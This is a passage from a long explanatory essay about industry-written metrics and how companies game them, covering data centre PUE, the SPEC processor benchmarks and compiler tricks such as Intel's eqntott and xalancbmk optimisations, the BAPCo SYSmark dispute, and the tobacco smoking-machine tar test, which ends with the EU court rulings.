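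Printing both grades on one label is therefore an advance, and more than many large operators offer. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), an analysis on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's blog, looked for public figures from the top twenty data centre companies. Thirteen reported both PUE and water usage effectiveness, and seven published no water figure. The published water figures are hard to compare because some companies count all the water they take in, others count only what they use up, and they almost never account explicitly for recycled water. Amazon Web Services, which had the lowest water figure, paid for the research, though according to the analysis its authors kept full editorial independence.

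*The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) describes an "efficiency paradox" in which operators can expand without limit while their average PUE and water scores stay low or even improve. This is plainly true, because the scores are ratios. A company that doubles its data centres and keeps a PUE of 1.1 uses twice as much electricity, which matters to people who share its grid or its river. The paper also makes the stronger claim that these metrics encourage operators to build larger and more power-hungry sites. It supports this with an illustrative example more than evidence, and growing demand for AI seems a sufficient reason to build. The paper's proposed remedies, which include reporting the trade-off between energy and water and taking account of local water stress, would make sense whether or not that claim is true.

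### The servers that PUE does not judge

The score's biggest omission is what the computers do with their power. Bitterlin estimated that servers around the world average close to 10 percent utilisation, excluding uniform workloads such as search engines. In 2017, the average idle server still drew about 35 percent of its full power, and the worst drew nearly 80 percent. *AxPUE* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment in which a server used 290 watts when idle and 300 at full load.

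Bitterlin's illustration is that a data centre with 60 percent utilisation and a PUE of 2 uses energy far more effectively than one with 10 percent utilisation and a PUE of 1.1. A rough calculation supports him. Assume that a server's power rises in a straight line from 35 percent when idle to 100 percent when fully busy. At 10 percent utilisation it draws about 42 percent of full power, and at 60 percent utilisation it draws 74. Energy per unit of work, where a fully busy server with no overhead scores 1, is then:

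$$\frac{1.1 \times 0.415}{0.10} \approx 4.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2 \times 0.74}{0.60} \approx 2.5$$

The site with the terrible PUE needs little more than half as much energy to do the same work.

Bitterlin suspects that this omission suited the industry. He writes that PUE drew attention away from "the very thing that the ICT industry didn't want exposed", which was that servers had inefficient power supplies and idled most of the time. He calls this "a very personal view" but adds that nobody who has heard it has disagreed.

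The Green Grid's membership makes the suspicion plausible, but there was also a good reason to measure the building's overhead first. At a PUE of 2.5, overhead takes 60 percent of a site's electricity, and much of that could be cut cheaply. At a PUE of 1.1, overhead is only 9 percent of the total, so the case for measuring more than overhead is much stronger now than it was in 2007.

Bitterlin himself considers PUE "nearly perfect" for its intended purpose, and blames its bad reputation on misunderstanding, marketing and the ease of manipulation. He argues that it was supposed to measure overhead, so it isn't a failure that it doesn't measure how efficiently servers use energy. He advises operators to choose one set of rules, apply it every year, and tell nobody else the result except to get tax relief on energy. This would remove most of the motive for gaming, but also most of the pressure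 on operators who don't care about waste, and customers and regulators would have no published scores to judge them by.

### What PUE achieved

The best long record of PUE comes from the Uptime Institute's surveys of operators. According to Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, the average fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.98 in 2011, 1.65 in 2014 and 1.58 in 2018. It rose to 1.67 the next year and has since gradually fallen to 1.52. Over the whole period, overhead per unit of computing energy therefore fell by about two-thirds.

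Most of the fall came early because operators made the easy improvements first. They let the air get warmer, fitted blanking panels, separated hot aisles from cold ones, and improved their controls and motors. Further gains have depended mainly on new buildings, while the old ones stay in service. More than a quarter of the respondents in 2026 worked in data centres over 15 years old. Donnellan and colleagues expect progress to remain slow, partly because companies are building more sites in deserts and the subtropics.

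The headline average, which has plateaued, gives a small company's server hall the same weight as an enormous new campus. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) calculates a capacity-weighted average of 1.36, which has improved faster than the headline figure since at least 2024. The typical building has barely changed, but more of the world's computing takes place in buildings with a lower PUE than is typical. Google's 1.10 means 3.6 times less overhead than the weighted average, which is still impressive but well below the 5.8 times it gets against the headline figure.

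Operators reported these figures themselves, using any flattering methods they chose. But gaming can't explain much of the early fall, because reassigning the lights or a backup system changes a score by a few hundredths, and the average fell by 0.85 in seven years. The repairs that lowered the average were also physical ones that saved energy.

It is harder to say how much of this PUE caused. Operators pay for electricity and would have found some of the waste without it. Newer equipment and larger companies would have helped too, and there is no data centre industry without PUE to compare against. Still, Donnellan and colleagues describe the years before 2014 as the time when operators first discovered how inefficient they were, and a number that anyone could calculate from two meters must have helped them see it. Brady and colleagues, who criticise the metric at length, credit it with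 creating competition over efficiency. Howe thinks it drove very significant improvements, and he reports that customers now write PUE requirements into their tenders. PUE probably deserves much of the credit for making operators examine their buildings, but less for what they built afterwards.

### Why few operators report anything better

Several metrics would correct particular faults in PUE. One is total-power usage effectiveness (TUE), which Michael Patterson of Intel and others proposed in the early 2010s. It multiplies PUE by a similar ratio for the inside of the server, the energy entering the IT equipment divided by the energy that reaches the electronic components:

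$$\text{TUE} = \frac{E_{\text{total}}}{E_{\text{IT}}} \times \frac{E_{\text{IT}}}{E_{\text{components}}} = \frac{E_{\text{total}}}{E_{\text{components}}}$$

The IT energy cancels out, so an operator can't improve TUE by moving a fan or a battery from the building into the rack. If 900 of the 1,000 MWh that the invented site uses for computing reaches the components, its TUE is 1.56. Warmer air raises it to 1.58, which correctly shows a loss. But TUE still counts an idle processor's electricity as useful, so it worsens to 1.74 if the site switches off idle servers and 90 percent of its computing energy still reaches the components.

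Only a metric that includes the work done can correctly score both warmer air and fewer servers. Energy productivity is the useful work a data centre does divided by the total energy it uses. If the invented site does the same work throughout, its energy productivity falls by about 1 percent with warmer air and rises by 49 percent with fewer servers. Zhou and colleagues proposed a metric of this kind in 2013, dividing the performance of applications by the power of the whole facility.

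Very few companies publish such figures. Fieni and colleagues found no cloud operator that reported even the server-level ratio, which researchers had described in 2013. They propose also measuring the energy that cloud management software uses before any customer's program runs.

The usual explanation is that the operator doesn't have the data. A colocation company rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. Equinix, one of the largest such firms, jokes in *The Sustainability Stack* (2025) that there is a good reason "shoes per kilowatt-hour" isn't a widely used metric. It has thousands of customers with different goals and regards PUE as the best efficiency metric available for its purposes. This explanation fits the Uptime survey, in which 94 percent of colocation providers record PUE but only 22 percent record server utilisation, which they would have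 to request from their customers.

That reason doesn't apply to companies that run their own machines. Donnellan and colleagues note that servers can already measure their utilisation, yet only about 42 percent of operators outside colocation collect the figure for sustainability purposes. Among all operators, 75 percent report a site's PUE to customers, governments or other outsiders, and 21 percent report utilisation. Regulators and customers haven't asked for utilisation figures, so an operator that published a low one would embarrass itself for no benefit.

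Utilisation would be a fairly crude substitute anyway, because a server can be busy with pointless work. Energy productivity avoids that problem only if people agree on what counts as useful work. Zhou and colleagues had to use different units for different jobs, such as requests answered for a search engine, data processed for an analysis and arithmetic operations for scientific computing. Nobody can add these up without deciding how many searches are worth one simulation. A fair comparison of two sites would also require a standard set of tasks for both to run, and companies would want a say in choosing it because their machines do better on some tasks than on others.

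## What happened when chip makers wrote the tests for their own chips?

In 1988, a small group of computer makers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) because the benchmarks then in use were mostly short artificial programs that didn't behave like the programs customers ran. In SPEC's history of its first thirty years, co-founder John Mashey recalls that performance engineers were "just so sick of being hassled with dumb benchmarks". Computer makers have had a standard set of SPEC tasks for comparing their machines since 1989.

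SPEC's members compete with each other. The committee behind its processor benchmark includes AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia (SPEC, 2026). These companies agreed to test their machines on real programs, hoping that good scores would be useful to buyers.

### How ten programs become one score

The first suite had ten programs, including a circuit simulator and a spreadsheet-sized Lisp interpreter. Case, in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, an article from 1992, explains the arithmetic. For each program, the tester divides the time that an old reference computer needed by the time that the new machine needs. If the reference computer took 500 seconds and the new machine takes 10, the ratio is 50. The overall score is the geometric mean of the ratios, which for ten programs is the tenth root of their product:

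$$\text{score} = (r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_{10})^{1/10}$$

Making any one program run *k* times as fast therefore multiplies the score by *k*<sup>1/10</sup>, so doubling a program's speed adds about 7 percent. This is fair to machines with different strengths, but it also means a company gains most by working on whichever program is easiest to speed up.

A company can raise its SPEC score without changing the chip. SPEC distributes its programs as source code, and the tester uses a compiler to translate them into instructions for the processor. A better compiler can make programs run much faster on the same chip. Customers also benefit from better compilers, so SPEC deliberately measures the compiler together with the processor and memory. But many of the companies that sell the machines also write the compilers, and they can read the test's source code.

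### One line of code

One of the original ten programs, matrix300, only multiplied matrices. It spent 99 percent of its time in a single line of code, according to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement. SPEC included it to test the memory system. The matrices did not fit in the cache, the small, fast memory close to the processor, so the processor spent much of its time waiting for data.

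Compiler writers reduced the wait with a technique called blocking. The compiler rearranges the calculation so that the processor works on pieces of the matrices small enough to fit in the cache, and does as much as it can with one piece before fetching another. On an IBM workstation, a compiler with blocking made matrix300 more than nine times as fast and had essentially no effect on eight of the ten programs. The workstation now ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the reference computer, and the other programs roughly 30 to 140 times as fast. By the formula above, a ninefold gain on one program raises the overall score by about 25 percent.

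It would be unfair to call this cheating, because blocking is useful to anyone who multiplies large matrices. Case described it as an important improvement in compiler technology, but he thought matrix300 counted for too much in the score, so buyers would overestimate what blocking could do for them.

SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite and made every program in the suite read its input from disk. Matrix300's input had been part of its code, so an aggressive compiler could use it to eliminate most of the work. One IBM workstation's score for floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with fractions) was 40 percent lower on the new suite than on the old one. Many vendors kept quoting their old scores, which were usually higher.

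### A small routine and a wrong answer

The 1992 suite kept a program called eqntott, which turns logical equations into truth tables. Weicker (1995), in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, reported that the program spent 79 to 85 percent of its time in one routine of about twenty lines. The routine compares two lists of small numbers, entry by entry, until it finds a difference. SPEC knew this when it kept the program but didn't think any optimisation could trivialise it. Weicker, who represented Siemens Nixdorf in SPEC, concluded that "if a program becomes a benchmark, compiler authors can become very creative".

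Some compilers added an extra check so that the routine moved on sooner when two entries were equal. Others fetched several entries at once, since each entry occupied only 16 bits and the processor could load 32 or 64 bits at a time. In *gcc as benchmark?*, a collection of his posts to online discussion groups, Mashey (1995) estimated that targeting these few lines raised the overall integer score by about 20 percent.

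In January 1996 Intel (1996) announced that its integer scores for the Pentium Pro and the faster Pentiums were about 10 percent too high because of a bug in a test version of its compiler. The compiler's optimisation of eqntott, one of six programs in the integer suite, had raised the overall score by 15 to 18 percent, so eqntott itself must have run between 2.3 and 2.7 times as fast. Motorola, a competitor, had found the error, according to Down To Earth's *A slip of speed* (1996).

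SPEC's tools check that each program gives the right output, but they did not catch the bug. Cliff Click, who discussed the case with Mashey online, explained that a faulty version of the routine could stop comparing too early and still produce the right answer on SPEC's input data. It might have produced wrong answers on other data.

Intel apologised, but it had already written in its published performance brief that it included some of the optimisations so that customers could compare its chips fairly with those of vendors who used the same trick. In the brief, Intel also acknowledged that the gain was much larger than expected and urged customers to use SPEC's 1995 suite, which left out eqntott. The fairness argument deserves some weight, because once one company uses a trick like this, the chips of a company that refuses look slower than they are. Amplifier makers who advertised accurate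 wattage in the 1960s faced a similar disadvantage.

### Mashey's ladder

After Intel's announcement, Mashey arranged the ways of raising a benchmark score in seven steps, from sensible to dishonest:

1. A user switches on the compiler's ordinary optimisations.
2. A user studies where the program spends its time and chooses settings to suit it, or rewrites the code if the rules allow that.
3. Compiler writers use the benchmark to find weaknesses in their compiler, and fix them for everyone.
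4. They add an optional setting for the benchmark, which may help some other programs and slow down others.
5. They add an optimisation that fits the benchmark precisely and has little use elsewhere.
6. The compiler recognises the benchmark itself. One Fortran compiler looked for the name "DONGARRA" in its input, took it as a sign that it was compiling the Linpack benchmark, and produced perfect code.
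7. The optimisation produces incorrect code, but the benchmark doesn't expose the mistake.

His example of step 5 is a compiler for Intel's i860 chip. Dhrystone, an old artificial benchmark, spent much of its time copying a string of exactly 30 characters. The compiler padded the string to 32 characters and copied it with four instructions, which made the Dhrystone score 30 to 40 percent higher than expected. The padding caused no errors, but real programs copy strings of many lengths.

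Mashey warned readers not to confuse matrix300 with step 5, because a real advance in compilers had happened to break the test. The case mostly belongs on step 3, although the IBM compiler also used special settings for matrix300 and one similar program, which is closer to step 4. The case also supports his conjecture that SPEC encouraged better compilers, because several companies bought or developed the technology for the sake of this one benchmark, and their customers could use it afterwards.

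The eqntott optimization is harder to place. Mashey put it on step 5. Click partly disagreed, because loading several small numbers at once is the right approach for tasks such as filtering a large image. But he added that compilers generally applied the trick only to code that closely matched eqntott, which is nearly step 6, and Intel's faulty version reached step 7. The same trick can therefore belong on at least three steps, depending on how widely the compiler applies it and how carefully its developers tested it, and a buyer can't tell which from the score alone.

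Weicker proposed that an optimisation should meet two criteria. It should produce correct code for all programs and speed up programs that resemble the benchmark without being identical to it. He did not accept a suspiciously high score as proof of foul play, because a legitimate optimisation can also produce one. Checking the second criterion requires writing a program that is "almost the benchmark" and seeing what the compiler does with it. Christopher Glaeser of the company Nullstone had published such programs for eqntott, but Weicker still considered the method more of an art than a technology.

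Blocking passes both criteria, but Intel's version of the eqntott optimisation fails on correctness. SPEC's members could not agree on whether SPEC should rule on individual optimisations, but they agreed that a benchmark should not tempt anyone to write code that speeds up the benchmark far more than other programs. Weicker concluded that SPEC should avoid programs that spend most of their time in one small section of code, however useful they are, and should change its benchmarks periodically so that special-case work is less worthwhile.

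### The 2,600 flagged results

SPEC replaced its processor suites less often over time. New ones came out in 1992, in 1995, at the end of 1999, in 2006 and in 2017, so the gap grew from three years to eleven. The 2017 suite was nearly seven years old when the next large dispute became public.

In February 2024, SPEC added a warning to more than 2,000 published results, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* gives a higher count. Server makers such as Dell and HPE had run the tests with Intel's compiler, mostly on Sapphire Rapids Xeon processors. SPEC had ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into other formats. It described the compiler's transformation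 as having "narrow applicability".

The effect on the overall score was modest. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* cites estimates by the technology site Phoronix that the speed score rose 9 percent and the rate score about 4 percent. The speed test runs one copy of each program, and the rate test can run many at once. Since xalancbmk is one of ten programs in each suite, these estimates imply it ran about 2.4 times as fast in the speed test and 1.5 times as fast in the rate test.

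ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* supports the same conclusion. It compares an older Intel-based server with a newer one that has almost identical processor cores and a higher clock speed. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk, and only the older one had used the disputed compiler. The servers came from different manufacturers, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it is hard to think of another reason for this pattern.

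The case falls somewhere around steps 5 and 6 on Mashey's ladder. Prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data suggests that the compiler recognised the test, while "narrow applicability" leaves open that a few other programs might have benefited. SPEC did not describe the transformation in its warning or allege that it produced wrong code. Tom's Hardware wrote that the transformation "essentially amounts to cheating". Intel told TechRadar that it respected the decision and was "focused on delivering real world workload performance".

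The warning came late. By the time SPEC announced that it would no longer publish results that used this optimisation, Intel had already removed it from its newest compiler. The affected versions ran from 2022.0 to 2023.0, and the optimisation was gone by version 2023.2.3. One of the flagged results (SPEC, 2023) dates from March 2023, so it was public for almost a year without the warning. ServeTheHome suspected that SPEC had found the problem well before announcing it. Many buyers of Sapphire Rapids servers had presumably made their choice before the warning appeared.

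### SPEC's defences

SPEC left the flagged results in its database, and a careful reader can still use them because SPEC has always published the ratio for every program as well as the overall score. Anyone can leave out xalancbmk and calculate the mean of the other nine. In 1991, the ratios for each program let readers see that an IBM workstation with a ratio of 730 on one program had much lower ratios on the rest. Mashey advised buyers to find out which programs in the suite best predicted the speed of their own software and to focus on those.

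SPEC also has two kinds of score. For a *base* score, the tester must use the same compiler settings for all programs in a suite written in the same language. For a *peak* score, the tester may choose different settings for each program. Under SPEC's current rules, a company must disclose the base score and may add the peak score. The base score rules out the special settings that IBM's compiler used for matrix300, but it doesn't stop a compiler from automatically recognizing a familiar piece of code under ordinary settings.

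The new suite of May 2026 came with a stricter rule against what SPEC calls "benchmark specials". If an optimisation looks for SPEC's file names, or depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark, that counts as evidence that it is a special. If it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75 percent, comparing the median of ten runs with and without it, that counts as evidence that it is not. If the evidence is mixed or absent, SPEC uses a list of more subjective indicators.

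This makes Weicker's second criterion measurable, which is better than arguing about it. The threshold is low, though. An optimisation that doubled the speed of a benchmark and made one other piece of code 2 percent faster would pass, unless someone could show that it relied on knowledge of SPEC's code. Comparing the two gains might be better.

Unlike the main database benchmarks, this SPEC benchmark has no independent auditor. SPEC openly assumes in its rules that the tester is honest, and it relies on competitors to check scores. If a company publicises a score, any SPEC member can request the raw file, and the company has ten working days to provide it. Motorola's discovery of Intel's error shows that competitors can do this well. They have the skill to find a rival's tricks and a reason to look, at least when they are not using the same trick themselves.

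Replacing the suite remains the most thorough remedy, but it takes years of work. Silber-Chaussumier reports in *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites* that the committee began work on the 2026 version in 2020. Volunteers spent hundreds of hours assessing 70 candidate programs, and SPEC offered up to $9,000 to people whose submissions it used. The new version has 52 benchmarks in four suites of 12 to 14 programs, so each program affects the score slightly less than in the original suite. In a suite of 14, a ninefold gain on one program would raise the score by 17 percent, compared with 25 percent in the original. SPEC planned to stop accepting results for the 2017 version in November 2026, six months after the launch, after which vendors would no longer be able to submit results from whichever version made their chips look better.

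### Who chooses the programs?

These defences protect a test after its authors have chosen its contents, but even well-meaning experts can choose badly. At SPEC's first meeting, Mashey recalls, everyone agreed within a minute that the circuit simulator SPICE was an ideal test of floating-point arithmetic. The sample circuits they had collected ran too quickly, so they substituted a longer one without checking it, and it turned out to use almost no floating-point arithmetic.

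A consortium can break up when its members want different things from the test. The Business Applications Performance Corporation (BAPCo), an association modelled on SPEC, writes SYSmark, a benchmark for ordinary personal computers. In June 2011 AMD resigned from BAPCo and refused to endorse the new version, SYSmark 2012. Nvidia and VIA also left (Walton, 2011, *AMD Resigns from BAPCo Over SYSmark 2012 Concerns*). VIA complained that the tests did not reflect how people use computers, while Nvidia gave no reason.

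AMD's marketing chief, Nigel Dessau, claimed that only a small number of the operations in SYSmark counted towards the score. According to TechSpot, he said that much of the score depended on file compression and recognising text in scanned pages, which ordinary users rarely do. Engadget's *AMD resigns from BAPCo consortium, denounces SYSmark 2012 benchmark* (2011) summarised the main objection, which was that the test rewarded a fast processor and ignored the graphics chip.

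AMD clearly stood to gain from a test that gave graphics more weight, because its newest products combined a processor with graphics that, in Walton's judgement, easily beat Intel's. But Walton also found some support for the complaint. SYSmark 2012 used Internet Explorer 8 and Firefox 3.6, although both browsers already had successors that used the graphics chip to display pages.

BAPCo, whose remaining members included Intel, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft, replied that it had used market research to choose the applications. Each member had one vote. AMD had helped create the development process and had voted for more than 80 percent of the milestones, and BAPCo had supported every proposal AMD made. BAPCo also denied threatening to expel AMD, and accused it of breaking a confidentiality agreement.

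If BAPCo's figures are right, they weaken AMD's claim that the consortium ignored its attempts to improve the test. Both accounts can be true only if AMD never formally proposed the changes it cared about most, perhaps because it expected to lose. AMD's votes for 80 percent of the milestones also reveal little if the disagreement was about the other 20 percent.

Outsiders had little information about the tests. Walton had the list of applications but not yet the weights. BAPCo distributed its tests as compiled programs, whereas SPEC gives its users source code to inspect. BAPCo's members had also promised to keep their discussions confidential. AMD said it would look at other benchmarks and might encourage the industry to form a new consortium with an open benchmark.

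## What happened when an industry's test was meant to measure harm?

A misleading SPEC score costs a buyer some money. Smokers were supposed to learn something about their risk of disease from the tar and nicotine figures that American cigarette companies advertised for decades, so a misleading figure could do much more damage.

Tar is what remains of the particles in cigarette smoke after subtracting water and nicotine, and it contains many of the chemicals that cause cancer. When studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, manufacturers competed to advertise the lowest tar. Each chose its own test, so buyers could not compare the results, as had happened with amplifiers. The FTC got the companies to drop such claims in 1960, but on 25 March 1966 it told the major manufacturers that they could generally state tar and nicotine yields if they measured them by the Cambridge Filter Method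 (FTC, 2008). Most public health officials then believed that less tar could mean less lung cancer, and the FTC wanted smokers to have uniform figures.

### The smoking machine

The FTC settled the details of the test in 1967 and began testing cigarettes in its own laboratory. A machine lights the cigarette and draws a 35-millilitre puff over two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette burns down to a set length. A fine glass-fibre pad, called the Cambridge filter, traps the particles, and the laboratory weighs them.

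These settings date from 1936, when Bradford, Harlan and Hanmer, three chemists at the American Tobacco Company, published a technique for smoking cigarettes in the laboratory. Almost any reasonable settings will give chemists a procedure that others can repeat, but telling smokers what they inhale is harder. The FTC acknowledged in 1967 that no two people smoke alike, and that its test could only compare cigarettes under identical conditions.

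### Holes in the filter

Manufacturers found that they could lower the result by making tiny holes in the filter. When the machine draws a puff, fresh air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. If *V* is the volume of the puff and *d* is the share of it that comes in through the holes, the volume drawn through the burning tobacco is

$$V_{\text{tobacco}} = V(1-d)$$

With *d* at 0.5, the machine's 35-millilitre puff pulls 17.5 millilitres through the tobacco. A smoker who covers the holes and takes a 55-millilitre puff pulls all 55 through it, about three times as much. With *d* at 0.8, the machine pulls 7 millilitres and the same smoker pulls 55, nearly eight times as much. Real yields don't follow this formula exactly, because airflow also changes how the tobacco burns and how much smoke the filter catches. But the formula shows why the machine tends to understate the lightest brands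 the most.

David Burns, who edited a US government review of the subject, told CancerNetwork that the holes are exactly where smokers can block them with their lips or fingers. He said this made "the perfect cigarette" for the industry, one that a company could advertise as low in tar but that still gave a fully satisfying dose of nicotine.

Smokers also puff harder or more often on a weak cigarette, because they are addicted to nicotine and tend to smoke until they get their usual dose. Researchers call this compensation.

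The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), the review that Burns edited, describes other design features that lower the reading. With faster-burning paper, the machine takes fewer puffs before the cigarette burns down, because it puffs only once a minute. A longer paper band around the filter makes the machine stop earlier and leave more tobacco unsmoked.

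A test known as Canadian Intense, developed for Canada's health ministry, takes larger and more frequent puffs and blocks all the holes. The University of Kentucky makes reference cigarettes that laboratories use to check their machines. One of them, the 1R6F, gives roughly these results:

| | Standard test | Canadian Intense |
|---|---|---|
| Puff volume | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Puff duration | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
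| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Holes in the filter | open | blocked |
| Tar | 9 mg | 29 mg |
| Nicotine | 0.7 mg | 1.9 mg |
| Carbon monoxide | 10 mg | 28 mg |

The same cigarette yields about three times as much of everything in the second test. Canadian Intense doesn't represent the average smoker either, since few people cover every hole on every puff. No fixed setting can, because people adjust how they smoke to the cigarette.

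A ventilated filter is a clear case of tailoring a product to the test. It would help a smoker who puffed like the testing machine and kept lips and fingers off the holes, but most of the companies' customers didn't smoke that way.

Competitors did object to one version of the trick. Around 1980, Brown & Williamson launched Barclay, which had air channels along the filter instead of ordinary ventilation holes, and advertised it as having 1 milligram of tar. After rivals complained, the FTC concluded that smokers' lips tended to close the channels, so the machine measured less tar than smokers inhaled. The agency sued to stop the company from advertising the figure. The rivals had no such reason to complain about ordinary holes, because they used them too.

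### Light cigarettes and disease

The average tar yield of American cigarettes, as measured by machine, fell from about 38 milligrams in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the 1990s. If smokers had been inhaling two-thirds less tar, their risk of lung cancer should eventually have fallen too.

In 1999 the US health secretary, Donna Shalala, asked government agencies to review the evidence on machine yields and disease, according to the National Cancer Institute. Their review, published two years later, found no sign that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Lung cancer among older smokers had kept rising. People who switched to a lower-yield brand of their own accord seemed to compensate fully for the missing nicotine. The review also concluded that smokers could not get meaningful information from the FTC's figures about how much tar they would take in, even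 when comparing brands.

Some earlier studies, however, had found somewhat less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or lower-tar brands. The National Cancer Institute gave reasons to doubt them. People who choose lighter cigarettes may differ from other smokers in ways that protect their health. Researchers had also usually compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which hides the effect of compensating for lighter cigarettes by smoking more of them.

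Later research mostly supports the review. In 2004 Jeffrey Harris and colleagues reported on about 940,000 Americans whose deaths researchers had tracked through the 1980s. Smokers of medium-tar, low-tar and very-low-tar filter cigarettes had similar risks of dying from lung cancer. Men who smoked unfiltered cigarettes with at least 22 milligrams of tar had a 44 percent higher risk than men in the medium-tar group, and for women the risk was 64 percent higher. So the tar figure was of some use in predicting risk at the high end of the scale, but apparently not in the range where companies later competed for health-conscious customers.

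Optimising for the test may even have harmed smokers. The US Surgeon General's 2014 report concluded that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had raised smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer. The evidence did not establish which changes were responsible, but the report described ventilated filters as a likely contributor. Light brands probably also did harm indirectly. Many smokers switched to them because they were worried about their health, and some might otherwise have quit.

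### What the companies argued

Tobacco companies argued that the test was meant only to rank brands under fixed conditions, and that no machine could predict what one person inhales. The FTC had said much the same in 1967. But a ranking is useful only if the error is about the same for every brand, and ventilation makes the error much larger for some brands than others. Two cigarettes with identical tobacco, one with ventilation holes and one without, can get very different scores yet deliver the same smoke to someone who covers the holes.

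Industry scientists also questioned how far smokers compensate. *Does smoking of ultra-low 'tar' cigarettes result in reduced intake* (Robinson, Stiles and colleagues, 2002), presented for R.J. Reynolds at a tobacco research congress in New Orleans, responded to the government review's claim that the lightest cigarettes did not reduce smokers' intake. Compensation may well be incomplete, especially when an experimenter rather than the smoker chooses the new brand, but even partial compensation would make the advertised tar figure badly misleading. A smoker who moves from a 15-milligram brand to a 5-milligram one and makes up 80 percent of the difference gets 13 milligrams of tar instead of the advertised 5.

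The companies' best argument was that they had done what the authorities wanted. The FTC had adopted the test, and health officials had encouraged people to choose lower tar. In 1987 the FTC closed its own laboratory and left routine testing to an industry-run one. An expert committee recommended changes to the test in the mid-1990s, but the 1966 guidance stayed in force for more than a decade afterwards. The FTC therefore shares the blame, though it had less information than the companies. In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major manufacturers had known about compensation for decades and had still marketed light cigarettes as less harmful.

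The FTC withdrew its guidance on 26 November 2008, after 42 years. Advertisers could no longer suggest that the agency endorsed the test. Occupational Health & Safety's *Guidance Allowing 'FTC Method' Claims for Cigarettes Rescinded* (2008) quotes the FTC's explanation that smokers of lower-rated cigarettes tend "to take bigger, deeper, or more frequent puffs". The agency had also conceded that its original reason for allowing the figures "no longer appears valid", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trade Commission Guidance Regarding Tar and Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes*.

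### From an industry laboratory to EU law

By then the method had spread well beyond the United States. The tobacco industry's research association, CORESTA, had recommended a test with the same 35-millilitre puff, and ISO's committee on tobacco, TC 126, had turned it into international standards. ISO's members are national standards institutes, but proposals for new standards usually come from the industry concerned.

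Bialous and Yach, in *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), studied internal documents that tobacco companies had to release after US lawsuits. Both worked with the World Health Organization's anti-tobacco programme. They concluded that the industry, acting through CORESTA, played a major part in producing the evidence and recommending the text for ISO's tobacco standards, and that those standards were an inadequate basis for regulation.

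In *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology* (2014), Baker, a scientist at British American Tobacco, objected that Bialous and Yach had relied on a few highly selective quotations from company memos. He rejected the claim that the industry had developed the method unilaterally within CORESTA. The history partly supports him, because the puff settings are twenty years older than CORESTA and a US government agency had adopted them. But the more serious worry is that the companies could help keep a flawed test in use without having invented it. They had a strong reason to do so once they had designed their products around it.

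The EU still relies on the ISO test. Its Tobacco Products Directive, adopted in April 2014, limits each cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide, and requires laboratories to measure all three by ISO methods. It also bans manufacturers from printing these yields on the packet. European lawmakers had evidently accepted that the yields mislead smokers, but kept using them to decide which cigarettes a company may sell.

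### The Dutch case

In 2018 the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, a Dutch campaign group, and 14 other applicants asked the Dutch product safety authority to enforce these limits on cigarettes as people smoke them. Tests by a Dutch public health institute had shown that yields exceed the EU limits with the holes covered, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Ruling Could Impact EU Smoke Measurement* (2022). *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), published on the foundation's website TabakNee, puts real yields at two to three times the official ones on average. The reference cigarette's results are broadly in line with that.

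The authority refused, and the applicants, who wanted it to use Canadian Intense, went to court in Rotterdam. The Rotterdam court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether the directive's reliance on the ISO test was valid. The Court upheld the directive in February 2022, in case C-160/20, according to its press release on the judgment, *Filter cigarettes* (2022). The tobacco industry's participation in writing the ISO standards did not invalidate them, because the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty does not forbid all industry participation.

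The Court also declined to consider the studies that the Rotterdam court had cited against the test, because they were newer than the directive. This is a normal rule for judging whether a law was valid when legislators passed it, but it means that once a law names a test, later evidence that the test doesn't work is not enough to have the law struck down. The main problem with this test was already well known. The American review was thirteen years old when the EU adopted the directive, and the FTC had withdrawn its guidance more than five years earlier.

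However, the Court also held that the ISO standards did not bind the general public, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal. They did bind manufacturers, who could obtain them from national standards bodies. If the standards did not bind the campaigners' foundation, the Dutch court in Rotterdam had to look for a method suited to measuring emissions "when a cigarette is consumed as intended". It then ruled for the foundation, because the ISO test took too little account of smokers blocking the filter.

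The Dutch authorities appealed, and so did Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and other companies. According to TabakNee, the product safety authority and the health ministry agreed in principle that the test was inadequate, so they were apparently defending the law more than the test. The appeal court sent further questions to Luxembourg, which led to a second judgment, in case C-155/24. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) reports its decision of 21 April 2026 that people who have had access to the ISO standards cannot rely on another method. The foundation had read the standards, so it could no longer use Canadian Intense to get cigarettes withdrawn. The Court added that the public must have free access to such standards and that the EU must pay for it, which also matters for AI standards.

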